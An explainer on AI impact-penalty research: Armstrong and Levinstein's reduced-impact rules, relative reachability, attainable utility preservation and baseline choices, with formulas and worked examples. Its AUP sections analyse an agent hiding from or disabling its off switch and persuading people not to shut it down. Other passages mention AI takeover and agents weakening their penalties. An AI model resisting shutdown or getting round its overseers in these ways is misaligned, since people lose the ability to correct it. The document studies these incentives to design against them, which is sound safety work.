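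Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a class of functions that probably contains the values people have or might come to have. The designers would add a variety of other functions in case the class had gaps. This requires much less knowledge of human values than writing down a good goal, because the set only has to include the right values, and nobody has to identify them. Letting the AI choose the functions that will limit it is obviously risky.

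The designers also have to choose a scale for each utility function. Utility functions have no natural units, and a function that runs from 0 to 100 produces gaps a hundred times as large as the same function running from 0 to 1. The maximum gap will then depend on whichever function has the largest numbers. Putting every function on a scale from 0 to 1 fixes this, but the penalty for a dangerous gamble is again too small, since a 2% chance of human extinction can change a score by at most 0.02. If one function instead subtracts a million for extinction, the same gamble lowers its score by 20,000. But changing the risk of extinction by one in a million then changes that score by 1, which may be enough to rule out almost any useful plan.

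Armstrong and Levinstein excluded from the set any function that depends directly on $X$. A function that gives 1 if the AI runs and 0 if it doesn't, for example, would produce a gap of 1 whatever the AI did. Other functions depend on $X$ indirectly. One based on how warm the air is in the computer's room will give nearly the same result, and it's hard to say where the exclusions should stop.

The collections of facts make it possible to detect effects that cancel out on average. Suppose forest cover will be 0.6 with the AI off, whoever wins an election. With the AI on, its plan will raise cover to 0.9 if Alice wins and cut it to 0.3 if Bob wins, and each is equally likely to win. Expected cover is then 0.6 with the AI on or off, so a comparison without further facts would show no impact. Given that Alice won, the difference is 0.3.

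But taking the maximum over every collection of facts creates a problem with accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a breakfast that swings a close election to count as low-impact. If $\mathcal{F}$ includes the facts that all the other votes are tied and that this voter will choose Alice only after eating apricots, the breakfast determines the winner, and $R$ is as large as the difference between Alice's government and Bob's. This holds even if the AI doesn't know these facts or thinks them unlikely. The designers could avoid this by allowing only facts that the AI already knows, or by giving unlikely facts less weight, but the formula does neither.

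*The mathematics of reduced impact* has another version of the idea that compares the relative importance of different facts. If nobody builds a powerful AI next year, the name of the next president matters more than whether some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack the human mind, but the order is reversed if an AI is trying to take over. Armstrong thought a penalty on such reversals could be very strong, because the AI would have to take over using only facts that were going to be important anyway, and in the right proportions. The 2017 paper mentions the importance of other facts as a possible measure, but its formula covers only the importance of $X$.

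### Undetectability

Under the third rule, an AI has a low impact if nobody can tell from the evidence fifty years later whether it ever ran. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a person who may have lived in London in the 19th century but of whom no record remains. If nobody today can tell from all the available evidence whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

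The question has to be about existence, because some details about a person can be impossible to settle even if that person mattered a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that nobody can now tell whether Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888. Asking only about $X$ and $\neg X$ avoids this problem.

A human investigator might miss the evidence, or the AI might have killed everyone who could look for it. The formula therefore uses an imaginary investigator with unlimited time and memory, whose probability estimates are $P$. The real AI has limited powers, so it can't carry out the ideal calculation, but it can estimate the result using its own probability estimates, $P'$. *Reduced impact AI* explains that the AI might, for instance, use $P'$ to estimate how much more certain the imaginary investigator would be about some question.

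In the simplest version, the investigator looks at all the data in a slice of the future and should find them equally probable whether or not the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that any AI could manage this, since an unlimited mind with all the data might always find some trace. They therefore changed the question to how much of the data the investigator would need:

$$R = \min_\rho \left\{ \mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid X, b)}{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X, b)}\right) > 10 \ \text{ or } \ \mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X, b)}{P(g^\rho \mid X, b)}\right) > 10 \right\}$$

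Here $g^\rho$ is a random sample containing a proportion $\rho$ of the data, $b$ is background knowledge from before the AI started, and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's expectation. The first fraction is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sample is if the AI ran than if it didn't. The second fraction is its reciprocal. $R$ is the smallest sample for which the AI expects one of them to pass 10, a threshold that Armstrong and Levinstein call somewhat arbitrary.

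Suppose the future data consist of a million records. A dominating AI has left traces everywhere, so each record doubles the likelihood ratio on average. Three records bring it to 8 and four bring it to 16, so $R$ is four in a million, or 0.000004. A quiet AI leaves fainter traces, and each record multiplies the ratio by only 1.001, so the investigator needs 2,304 records and $R$ is 0.002304.

The quiet AI has the higher $R$, about 576 times that of the AI that took over. Because $R$ rises as impact falls, using it unchanged in $u - \mu R$ would reward the AI for leaving as many traces as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote this quantity as a new measure of $R$ without reversing it.

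The method of reversal matters. Subtracting each value from 1 gives 0.999996 for the dominating AI and 0.997696 for the quiet one, which hardly separates them. Dividing 1 by each value gives 250,000 and about 434. The designers also need a rule for an AI that the investigator never detects, for which the natural penalty is zero.

*Reduced impact AI* had used the expected likelihood ratio as the penalty. This was roughly the right idea, but the ratio can become enormous because some data, such as a clear recording of the AI at work, are almost impossible if the AI never ran. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving data with a ratio of a trillion, that chance alone adds a million to the expected penalty. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky recalls a proposed penalty on a whiteboard whose denominator could get very close to zero. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort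 on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. Counting the sample needed to reach a fixed threshold avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on how far the ratio exceeds 10.

*Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes a version, developed with Yudkowsky, that compares the AI with something known to be harmless. One computer runs a paperclip-making AI in a shielded room, and another, in a similar room, calculates digits of the number *e* until someone deletes the program. Fifty years later, an imaginary superintelligence samples data about the universe at random. The AI counts as low-impact if the superintelligence needs as much evidence to reach a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 about the AI as about the other program. Even the harmless program emits a little radiation, so the AI can leave that much evidence too.

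This version gets the direction right and gives the designers a standard for how much evidence is too much. Armstrong also saw an obvious way it could fail. The AI could fill the universe with paperclips, find out whether the other program had run, and spread that information everywhere too, making the AI and the other program equally easy to detect. He suggested counting only evidence for the other program that is not also evidence for the AI, since a message about digits of *e* on every planet would reveal that the AI had been active. The 2017 formula avoids this problem because it has no comparison program.

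Even with its direction corrected, the threshold can miss a catastrophe that was already reasonably likely. If a world war has a 20% chance in the next fifty years and the AI makes it certain, the AI has made the war only five times as probable. If the AI leaves no other evidence, the ratio never reaches 10, so the investigator never detects the AI and the penalty is zero. The first rule would give a gap of 0.8 if war were one of its variables and the designers compared the variables separately. An AI could also destroy evidence to lower its penalty. A harmless slogan on every banknote, by contrast, would be very easy to find, so evidence that the AI ran is a doubtful guide to how much harm it did.

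### Comparing the shape of the future

The first three rules all require the designers to choose something, such as variables, utility functions or a sample of data. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that a fourth approach could avoid some of these choices by comparing only the shapes of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many different outcomes. A powerful AI with a fixed goal will push the world towards a few outcomes that suit that goal, so the distribution should have a noticeably different shape, even to someone who doesn't know what the outcomes are.

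The paper suggests comparing means, variances and peaks. One could also compare entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In the harvest example, the entropy is 1.49 bits with the AI off. The modest AI barely changes it, to 1.50 bits, while the dominating AI reduces it by more than half, to 0.57.

However, an AI can change the future completely without changing the shape of the distribution. If it swaps the probabilities of a high and a low harvest, so that they become 0.20 and 0.50, the entropy and the height of every peak stay the same, but a low harvest is now the most likely outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worried that, because the comparison captures so little about the world, an AI might produce a distribution formally similar to the baseline which in practice describes a world highly optimised for its goal. Means and variances would change with the swap, but they depend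 on a measure of distance between worlds, which the designers would still have to choose. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the descriptions to agree under many natural measures of distance.

The usual way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution serves as a description of the other:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\neg X} \,\|\, P_X) = \sum_w P(w \mid \neg X) \log \frac{P(w \mid \neg X)}{P(w \mid X)}$$

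Every world in which the AI stays off has some probability given $\neg X$ and zero probability given $X$, so the fraction's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. This is true of any AI, however little it does, so the divergence can't distinguish a good plan from a bad one. Swapping the two distributions fails for the same reason.

The divergence works well on cells. For the harvest, it is about 0.001 bits with the modest AI and 2.0 bits with the dominating one. But using cells brings back the list of variables that this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

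In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had tried description length instead. He wanted the distributions with and without the AI to take about equally long to describe, and a short description to be enough to get from the first to the second. But he noticed that the shortest description of the future with the AI might be the AI's source code plus the fact that it ran, however drastic its effects. He therefore proposed allowing only much shorter descriptions, which would have to leave out some detail.

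Armstrong and Levinstein next considered divergences that cannot become infinite, namely bounded Bregman divergences. Researchers use this family of measures to quantify the information needed to move from one distribution to another. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped one of them might work but left the question open. A bounded divergence also conflicts with their wish for a penalty with no upper limit.

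The simplest member of the family squares the difference in probability for each history and adds up the results. The total can never exceed 2, but removing the infinity is not enough. If there are four equally likely histories without the AI and four different ones with it, each of the eight contributes $0.25^2$, for a total of 0.5. If the AI instead leaves only two equally likely histories, the total rises to 0.75, and if it leaves a hundred, the total falls to 0.26. Because no history is possible both with and without the AI, the penalty depends only on how widely each distribution is spread. An AI whose four equally likely futures all end in human extinction gets the same penalty as one whose four all go well.

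## Relative reachability and attainable utility

Armstrong and Levinstein's four rules all compare how the world is likely to turn out with the AI on and with it off. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. instead compare what the agent can do. Their penalties are large if the agent breaks a vase, because it can no longer make the vase whole, but small if it puts a vase on the wrong shelf, because it can move the vase back.

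This approach addresses a weakness of measures based on distance. Suppose a box stands in a robot's way. The robot can push the box one cell to the right and push it back later, or push it one cell down into a corner, where it will stay for good. A measure based on position penalizes both pushes equally because each moves the box by one cell. The designers could add a variable for boxes in corners, but then they would be listing side effects by hand again.

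Distances are also the same in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this gives an agent that breaks a safe vase the same penalty as one that saves a vase about to break. They wanted to penalize irreversible effects like breaking a vase more than reversible ones like saving it, since the agent can still break a saved vase afterwards.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

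The *reachability* of a state is how easily the agent can get there from another state. In its simplest form, it is the highest probability of ever arriving, over all the policies the agent could follow. If nothing in the environment happens by chance, this is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it can't. Krakovna and colleagues also define a version that takes time into account:

$$C(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;\,y)}\right]$$

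Here $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73, and one the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, travel time stops mattering and the formula gives the simpler version.

The obvious way to turn this into a penalty is to measure how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. This is *unreachability*:

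$$1 - C(S_t; S'_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the current state and $S'_t$ the baseline state. Some earlier methods worked in a similar way. They trained a second policy to return the agent to its starting state, and used that policy's chances of success to judge whether the agent was doing something irreversible.

The unreachability penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Once it breaks the first, it can never return to a baseline in which every vase is whole, so the penalty rises to its maximum of 1 and breaking the other 99 adds nothing. The same thing happens whenever the task itself requires an irreversible step. An agent that has to make an omelette reaches the maximum penalty when it breaks the first egg, and could then wreck the kitchen without increasing the penalty.

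Krakovna and colleagues solved this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline state. *Relative reachability* is the average loss in reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d(S_t; S'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(C(S'_t; s) - C(S_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

For each state $s$, the formula compares how easily the agent could reach $s$ from the baseline with how easily it can reach $s$ now. If $s$ has become harder to reach, the difference counts towards the penalty; otherwise it counts as zero. The 2018 paper adds up these losses, while the 2019 revision also divides by the number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

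Suppose the robot with the box could reach ten states from the baseline. If it pushes the box aside, it can reach nine. It can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting arrangement. If it pushes the box into the corner, it can reach only five.

| Situation | States the agent can reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
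| Baseline | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Box pushed aside | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Box in the corner | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose that keeping the box out of the corner takes two extra steps, and each step loses the robot one point. If the penalty counts once, any penalty weight above 5 makes the longer route better under relative reachability, because the 0.4 difference in penalty, multiplied by the weight, is then more than the 2 points lost. Under unreachability, no weight makes the longer route better, because both routes have the same penalty. The robot takes the shorter one or, if the weight is high enough, doesn't move at all.

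The formula applies the maximum to each state separately, so gains can't cancel losses. This is one of its advantages over *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues expected an agent that maximises empowerment to avoid many irreversible side effects, since breaking things reduces its control. But a penalty on the overall drop in empowerment would let the agent trade one ability for another. It could destroy a vase and bring in another object that gives it as many new options as it lost, without changing its empowerment. Relative reachability would still count every state with the vase intact as a loss.

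### How the penalty grows

Krakovna and colleagues use an environment with two vases to check that further damage adds to the penalty. It has four states, because each vase can be whole or broken. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, and breaking the other makes a third unreachable. The average loss of reachability is therefore 0.5 after one vase and 0.75 after two.

In the same calculation with a hundred vases, each vase the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so the penalty after $k$ broken vases is $1 - 0.5^k$. After ten vases the penalty is 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total. Relative reachability therefore penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but it gives the agent almost no reason to stop after the tenth.

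This happens because the formula weights every state equally. Since people care much more about some states than others, Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights and learning those weights from human feedback. That could make the later vases count, but the designers would again need information about what people value.

The discount factor also affects the penalty. Without discounting, only irreversible effects count. With discounting, reversible effects are also penalized if they make some states take longer to reach. Krakovna and colleagues calculated the penalties for a four-state version of the robot that has to carry a box past a vase. As totals rather than averages, the penalties are $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2$ for the route through the vase and $2(1 - \gamma^2)$ for the two-step detour.

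At $\gamma = 0.9$, these penalties are 2.71 and 0.38, so the agent takes the detour unless the penalty weight is very low. At $\gamma = 0.4$, they are 1.56 and 1.68, so the detour has the higher penalty even though it breaks nothing. With such heavy discounting, the penalty for having to walk back is almost as large as the penalty for losing a state for good.

Another difficulty is that an agent in a large environment can almost never restore every detail of an earlier state. Walking across a carpet, for example, moves some of its fibres. Krakovna and colleagues therefore defined a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. A state at distance $\delta$ from the target receives credit $e^{-\delta}$, which is 0.90 at distance 0.1 and 0.05 at distance 3. This solves the carpet problem but requires a measure of distance between states, and choosing one was a large part of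 the difficulty with the earlier methods.

Krakovna and colleagues thought the ideal form of their measure was impractical beyond small simulated environments, because the agent has to know every state and how easily it can get from each one to every other. They suggested using a smaller set of representative states instead. They also warned that an agent that is still learning gets no penalty for cutting off states it doesn't know about, so it may cause side effects during training.

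### Scoring an action by other goals

Turner and colleagues measured the agent's abilities in terms of goals instead of states. In AUP, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ in addition to the reward function $R$ for the task. The agent doesn't pursue these auxiliary goals. It only estimates how well it could pursue each of them after taking a given action, and compares this with how well it could do so after the no-op:

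$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Here $Q_{R_i}$ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal $i$. The comparison starts afresh at each step.

The size of this sum depends on the numbers in the reward functions, so Turner and colleagues divided it by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

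The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Here is an example with three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of the no-op | Q-value of the action | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **22** | **4** |

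PENALTY is 4 and SCALE is 20, so the scaled penalty is 4/20 = 0.2. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the agent loses 0.1, and an action that earns a task reward of 1 scores 0.9. PENALTY is 4 even though the total number of points available has risen by only 2, because a loss on one goal can't cancel a gain on another.

Because PENALTY is divided by SCALE, multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same factor doesn't change the result. If every reward were ten times as large, PENALTY would be 40, SCALE would be 200, and the result would still be 0.2. But SCALE doesn't balance the goals against each other, so a goal with much larger rewards can dominate the penalty, as in the 2017 measure over utility functions. Turner and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by drawing every auxiliary reward from between 0 and 1.

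Adding a constant to the rewards also changes the scaled penalty, even though the agent's abilities stay the same. At Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, an extra point at every step adds 250 to each Q-value. The changes in the table would stay the same, but SCALE would rise from 20 to 770 and the scaled penalty would fall from 0.2 to about 0.005. They also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. This avoids the problem because the added constant cancels out of both penalties.

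The agent can learn all of these values from the same experience. After each action, it updates its Q-values for every auxiliary goal, uses them to calculate the penalty, and updates the Q-values that guide its behaviour. Turner and colleagues proved that these estimates converge to fixed values with probability 1 in a finite-state environment, under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

### Why random goals might protect the right one

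AUP does not require the designer to include the correct goal among the auxiliary ones. Turner and colleagues claim that even randomly generated goals can be enough to make the agent careful. They treat the design of a reward function as a game with several rounds. The agent should therefore avoid losing its ability to pursue a corrected goal in a later round, even though it doesn't yet know what that goal will be.

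The argument for penalizing changes in attainable utility is that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make others harder too. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and damaging a machine interferes with making any product that needs it. The goals affected by such accidents probably include the one the designers should have specified. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue many different goals, it may preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if no one has identified it.

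Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still describes this as a hope. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he had only an intuitive explanation when he wrote the first paper in 2019. For example, an agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, and one that becomes faster will probably get better at both. He began his later work on power-seeking partly to find out why this should be true in general.

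Turner proved that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. This gives some support to the idea that a few random goals can reveal when the agent is losing options that most goals depend on. But it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular goal, and the goal people actually have could depend on a detail that makes little difference to a typical random goal.

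In the box example, suppose each auxiliary goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to each of the ten states, and the agent can go straight to the best state it can reach and stay there. The highest of $n$ such rewards is on average $n/(n+1)$, so the agent can expect 0.909 per step with ten states available, 0.900 with nine and 0.833 with five. Over many random goals, the scaled penalty is therefore about 0.01 for pushing the box aside and 0.083 for pushing it into the corner. These penalties are much smaller than the 0.1 and 0.5 from relative reachability, but the push into the corner still gets the larger one.

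The same method is much less sensitive in a larger environment. If the robot can reach 1,000 states and loses half of them, the average penalty is only about 0.001, because a random goal almost always has another state that is nearly as good. This calculation ignores travel time, which also changes Q-values in practice. By contrast, if damage leaves the robot unable to do anything, its Q-values for all the goals may drop to zero, making the scaled penalty 1. Random goals are therefore best at detecting events that affect nearly every goal.

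Turner and colleagues expected that a small number of goals related to the task would work well in more realistic settings. They imagined training an agent to handle vases, clean, and then make widgets. When the designers give it a more ambitious task, it can use what it learned about the earlier goals to calculate its penalty. It will then have a reason to avoid breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment. This method requires designers to choose the goals, but not to list the accidents the agent should avoid.

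Even random goals depend on a choice, because someone has to decide what the rewards are about. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, pointed out that people care about the temperature and pressure of the air in a room, but a random goal might concern the position of each molecule. Turner replied that he would express the auxiliary goals in the same form as the task's reward function, which probably already divides the world into useful objects and features. This makes AUP easier to apply, but its penalty will be unreliable if the task's description leaves out whole categories of things that matter.

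### When the two methods coincide

Reachability is one kind of ability to achieve a goal. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives the agent 1 point when it first reaches a particular state and nothing otherwise. If the agent needs three steps to get there and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the most it can attain is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, which equals the state's discounted reachability.

A designer can therefore turn AUP into relative reachability by using one such goal for every state, counting only decreases, replacing SCALE with the number of states, and using the same baseline as Krakovna and colleagues. For this reason, Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of AUP, although this is true only of the general approach and not of the exact formula above.

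The more general approach can account for losses that reachability misses. Krakovna and colleagues noted that their measure counts the steps needed to reach a state but not the reward the agent loses on the way. A state might be one step away and still be a poor option because that step would destroy something valuable. An auxiliary reward function can subtract points for that destruction.

AUP can also use far fewer goals than there are states. In an environment with 10,000 states, relative reachability compares 100 million pairs of states. With Turner and colleagues' defaults of 30 auxiliary goals and five possible actions, AUP needs 1.5 million Q-values. A table that size is still too large for a realistic environment, but a learning system can estimate Q-values without storing each one.

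### Losing abilities and gaining them

Relative reachability counts only decreases in what the agent can do, while AUP also counts increases. Turner and colleagues admit that this seems odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. Their main reason for counting increases concerns the off switch.

Suppose the designers notice a mistake and are about to switch the agent off. If the agent does nothing, it will collect only a little more reward before it stops, so its Q-values for three auxiliary goals are all 1. If it hides in the factory, it can go on working, and the Q-values are 10, 8 and 2. Hiding raises all three values, so a penalty that counts only decreases is zero, and the agent will hide if this lets it finish its task.

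The absolute changes are 9, 7 and 1, which add up to 17. Dividing by the no-op total of 3 gives a scaled penalty of about 5.7. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty for hiding is more than 2.8 points, so the agent will accept shutdown if the task is worth only 1 point. This assumes that the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

The absolute version doesn't encourage the agent to switch itself off either. If the agent would otherwise keep running with Q-values of 10, 8 and 2, shutting down reduces all three to zero and gives a scaled penalty of 1. Turner and colleagues wanted this combination, in which the agent accepts shutdown when people choose it but has no reason to bring it about.

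The protection depends on how likely the agent thinks a shutdown attempt is. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone will try to switch it off, its Q-values add up to 19.83 after the no-op and 20 after disabling the switch. The scaled penalty for disabling the switch is then less than 0.01, and a weight of 0.5 reduces it to about 0.004 points. If the task is worth 1 point and a shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing it, disabling the switch raises the agent's expected reward by 0.01, which is more than the penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the switch early, while nobody is planning to use it.

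In the AXRP interview, Turner thought AUP could help people switch an agent off in some settings, but he would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it. An agent could leave its off switch alone and still persuade people not to use it. AUP discourages such manipulation only to the extent that it increases the agent's power.

Counting increases also matters in cases other than the off switch. An agent that takes over a company's computers may not lose access to any state, so relative reachability gives it no penalty. AUP penalizes it heavily because the computers would help with almost any goal. Armstrong and Levinstein were mainly worried about agents that gain power in this way, and a measure that counts only decreases may not penalize them until they start closing off options.

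The drawback is that AUP also penalises useful improvements. In the example with three goals, the agent got 1 point worse at one goal and 3 points better at another. A decrease-only version would give a scaled penalty of 1/20 = 0.05, while AUP gives 0.2, three quarters of which comes from the improvement. AUP will likewise penalise an agent for opening a locked door, repairing a tool or clearing a blocked corridor, even if everyone is pleased with the result.

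The problem is worse when an agent prevents a disaster. If a fire is about to destroy a workshop, a robot that puts it out saves its ability to do everything the workshop allows. The absolute penalty for this is large, and it grows with the damage the fire would have done. Dividing by SCALE makes it larger still, because the agent could achieve little if the workshop burned down. The designers can make the task reward high enough to outweigh the penalty, but only if they anticipate the fire.

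This brings back the symmetry that Krakovna and colleagues criticised in distance measures. Before scaling, an agent that saves a doomed vase gets the same penalty as one that breaks a safe vase. With some baselines, it also has a reason to undo the rescue. A decrease-only penalty lets the agent save the vase freely but also lets it avoid shutdown, since both actions preserve options that would otherwise disappear. To treat them differently, the penalty would need some information about which event people want, the vase breaking or the shutdown.

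### What will happen and what could happen

Armstrong and Levinstein's second rule, like AUP, uses many goals. It measures what is likely to happen to each goal, while AUP measures how much of each goal the agent could attain, so an action can score high on one measure and low on the other.

Suppose an AI builds ten thousand logging machines and stores them in a warehouse, with no plan to use them. The expected value of a utility function that measures how much forest will survive barely changes, so the 2017 measure would detect the machines only if another function in its set was sensitive to them. Under AUP, the penalty rises before any trees are cut, because the machines make a goal of clearing forests much easier to attain.

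Suppose an AI that manages an office turns the heating down to 12 degrees and plans to leave it there all winter. The expected comfort of the people inside falls sharply, and the 2017 measure can register the whole drop. The AUP penalty is small, because the AI could turn the heating up again at any time. If the office warms up within one step, and an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each warm step, that goal's Q-value falls from 250 to 249 at a discount factor of 0.996. AUP therefore gives little protection against harm that continues only because the agent chooses not to stop it.

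The two methods also combine their goals differently. Armstrong and Levinstein take the largest change for any utility function, so a severe effect on one goal produces a large penalty. AUP adds up the changes and divides by the goals' total Q-value. If there are 30 auxiliary goals with equal Q-values and the agent loses all ability to pursue one, the scaled penalty is only 1/30. This makes AUP less sensitive to one strange goal in the set, but also to a serious loss that affects only one goal.

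Another difference is that AUP measures only the robot's abilities. When a robot breaks someone's vase, the obvious loss is that the owner can no longer use it, but AUP counts only what the robot can no longer do. Filan raised this point on AXRP, and Turner answered that the robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. He added that a robot's abilities don't always match a person's. For instance, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

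Turner agreed that this justification depends on people keeping some control over the agent. If they can't redirect it, its ability to pursue their goals does them little good. The agent may keep all its options open and still pursue the wrong goal, though perhaps more modestly.

A penalty based on the agent's own abilities may also be easier for the agent to get around. In 2020, Armstrong concluded that an agent can weaken such penalties in ways that don't work against "twenty billion questions", which measures changes in the world itself.

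## Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

After 2017, researchers mostly compared an agent's abilities with those it would have in one of three baseline states. The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

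The starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines can be very different. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one cell to the right at every step, and the dish starts in cell 1. On the second step the agent pushes the dish off the belt, and on the third it walks away.

| Baseline | Baseline state $S'_t$ | Where the dish is in the baseline after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $S_0$ | Cell 1 |
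| Inaction | The result of $t$ no-ops from $S_0$ | Cell 4 |
| Stepwise inaction | The result of one no-op from $S_{t-1}$ | On the floor beside the belt |

Only the stepwise baseline includes what the agent has already done. Naiff and Goel group the 2017 baseline with the inaction baseline because the AI never acts in either, although the AI is absent from the 2017 baseline and present but inactive in the other.

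### An idle machine and a missing one

Krakovna and colleagues took their inaction baseline from the 2017 proposal. In their 2018 paper, they describe it as the state that would hold if nobody had deployed the agent, but they also use the name for the state the agent would have reached by following some safe default policy. In a gridworld, a simulated environment made of square cells, the simplest default policy is to take the no-op, an action that does nothing, at every step.

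The two versions lead to different worlds if people can see the machine. Suppose a hospital orders a delivery robot. If the robot never arrives, a porter carries the boxes. If it arrives and stands still, the staff wait for it, complain and call an engineer. The no-op baseline therefore includes an engineer's visit that would not happen if the robot had never arrived.

The no-op baseline has the advantage of removing some of the difference that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted their box to hide. Whether or not the robot is working, it takes up space in the corridor and the staff know they own it, so these effects cancel out in the comparison. But people can still tell a working robot from an idle one and may treat the two differently.

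Designers have another reason to use the no-op baseline when a penalty is based on the agent's abilities. An agent that is off can't reach any state. If designers took the 2017 baseline literally, the agent would have no abilities in the baseline to lose, so the relative reachability penalty would be zero whatever it did. To avoid this, they would have to imagine placing a working agent in the baseline world. The no-op baseline usually avoids the problem, but it returns if the hospital staff would soon give up on an idle robot and unplug it.

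A no-op is also easier to simulate than the AI being switched off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had their agent learn what a no-op does by trying it. In states where it had not tried one, it assumed that nothing would change. In their small environments, this gave similar results to an exact model of the no-op. An AI can't use this method to learn what happens while it is switched off.

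Outside a gridworld, it is less clear what doing nothing means. For a robot arm, it could mean holding its position or cutting the power to its motors. Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that this ambiguity could be an obstacle to using such measures in realistic environments. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest treating an empty string as doing nothing.

### Stopping a person from eating

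The starting-state baseline needs no simulation, because the agent only has to know the state it began in. Its main fault is that it encourages interference, where the agent stops changes it did not cause in order to lower its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues built the conveyor belt environment to show this. The belt carries a dish of sushi to a person at the right-hand end, who eats it. The agent can move the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's cell, but gets no reward for doing so.

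Suppose the agent can reach all 20 of the environment's states at the start, and the dish is uneaten in ten of them. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach those ten, so the relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state is 0.5. If the agent instead takes the dish off the belt, it loses only the states in which the dish is further back, since the belt never runs backwards. If there are four such states, the penalty is 0.2. With a penalty weight of 10, taking the person's food therefore reduces the agent's penalty by 3 points at each step where it applies.

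In the inaction baseline, the person also eats the sushi. The states with an uneaten dish are out of reach in both situations, so the penalty for letting the person eat is zero. The stepwise baseline gives the same result because, just before the dish reaches the end of the belt, the person is about to eat it whether the agent takes a no-op or keeps walking.

In a deterministic environment, an agent that always does nothing matches either inaction baseline exactly, so its penalty is zero. This is the lowest possible penalty, so the penalty alone can never give the agent a reason to start interfering.

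Without discounting, relative reachability does not penalise the agent for moving the sushi dish to the floor, because the agent could still put it back and let the person eat. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that an agent that knocked the dish off by accident had no incentive to return it. They expected discounting to help, since the extra steps needed to put the dish back would then count as a loss.

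With some deviation measures, the starting-state baseline does not cause interference. Krakovna explained on AXRP that a penalty for being unable to return to the starting state gave the agent no reason to take the sushi. The moving belt makes that state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the agent's actions do not change the penalty. She regarded this as an artefact of the gridworld. In an environment where the agent could restore the starting state by stopping someone else's action, the same penalty would give it a reason to do so.

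### Clinginess

Now suppose the robot's task is to bring the sushi from the kitchen to the person's table. If the robot had done nothing since the start, the sushi would still be in the kitchen, uneaten. Once the person eats it, the robot can no longer reach any state with uneaten sushi, whereas all of those states are still reachable in the inaction baseline. The robot can therefore lower its penalty by delivering the sushi and then preventing the person from eating it.

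The inaction baseline therefore protects what people would have done anyway, but not what they do in response to the agent. This is a serious fault, since people usually want an agent's help to do something they otherwise couldn't.

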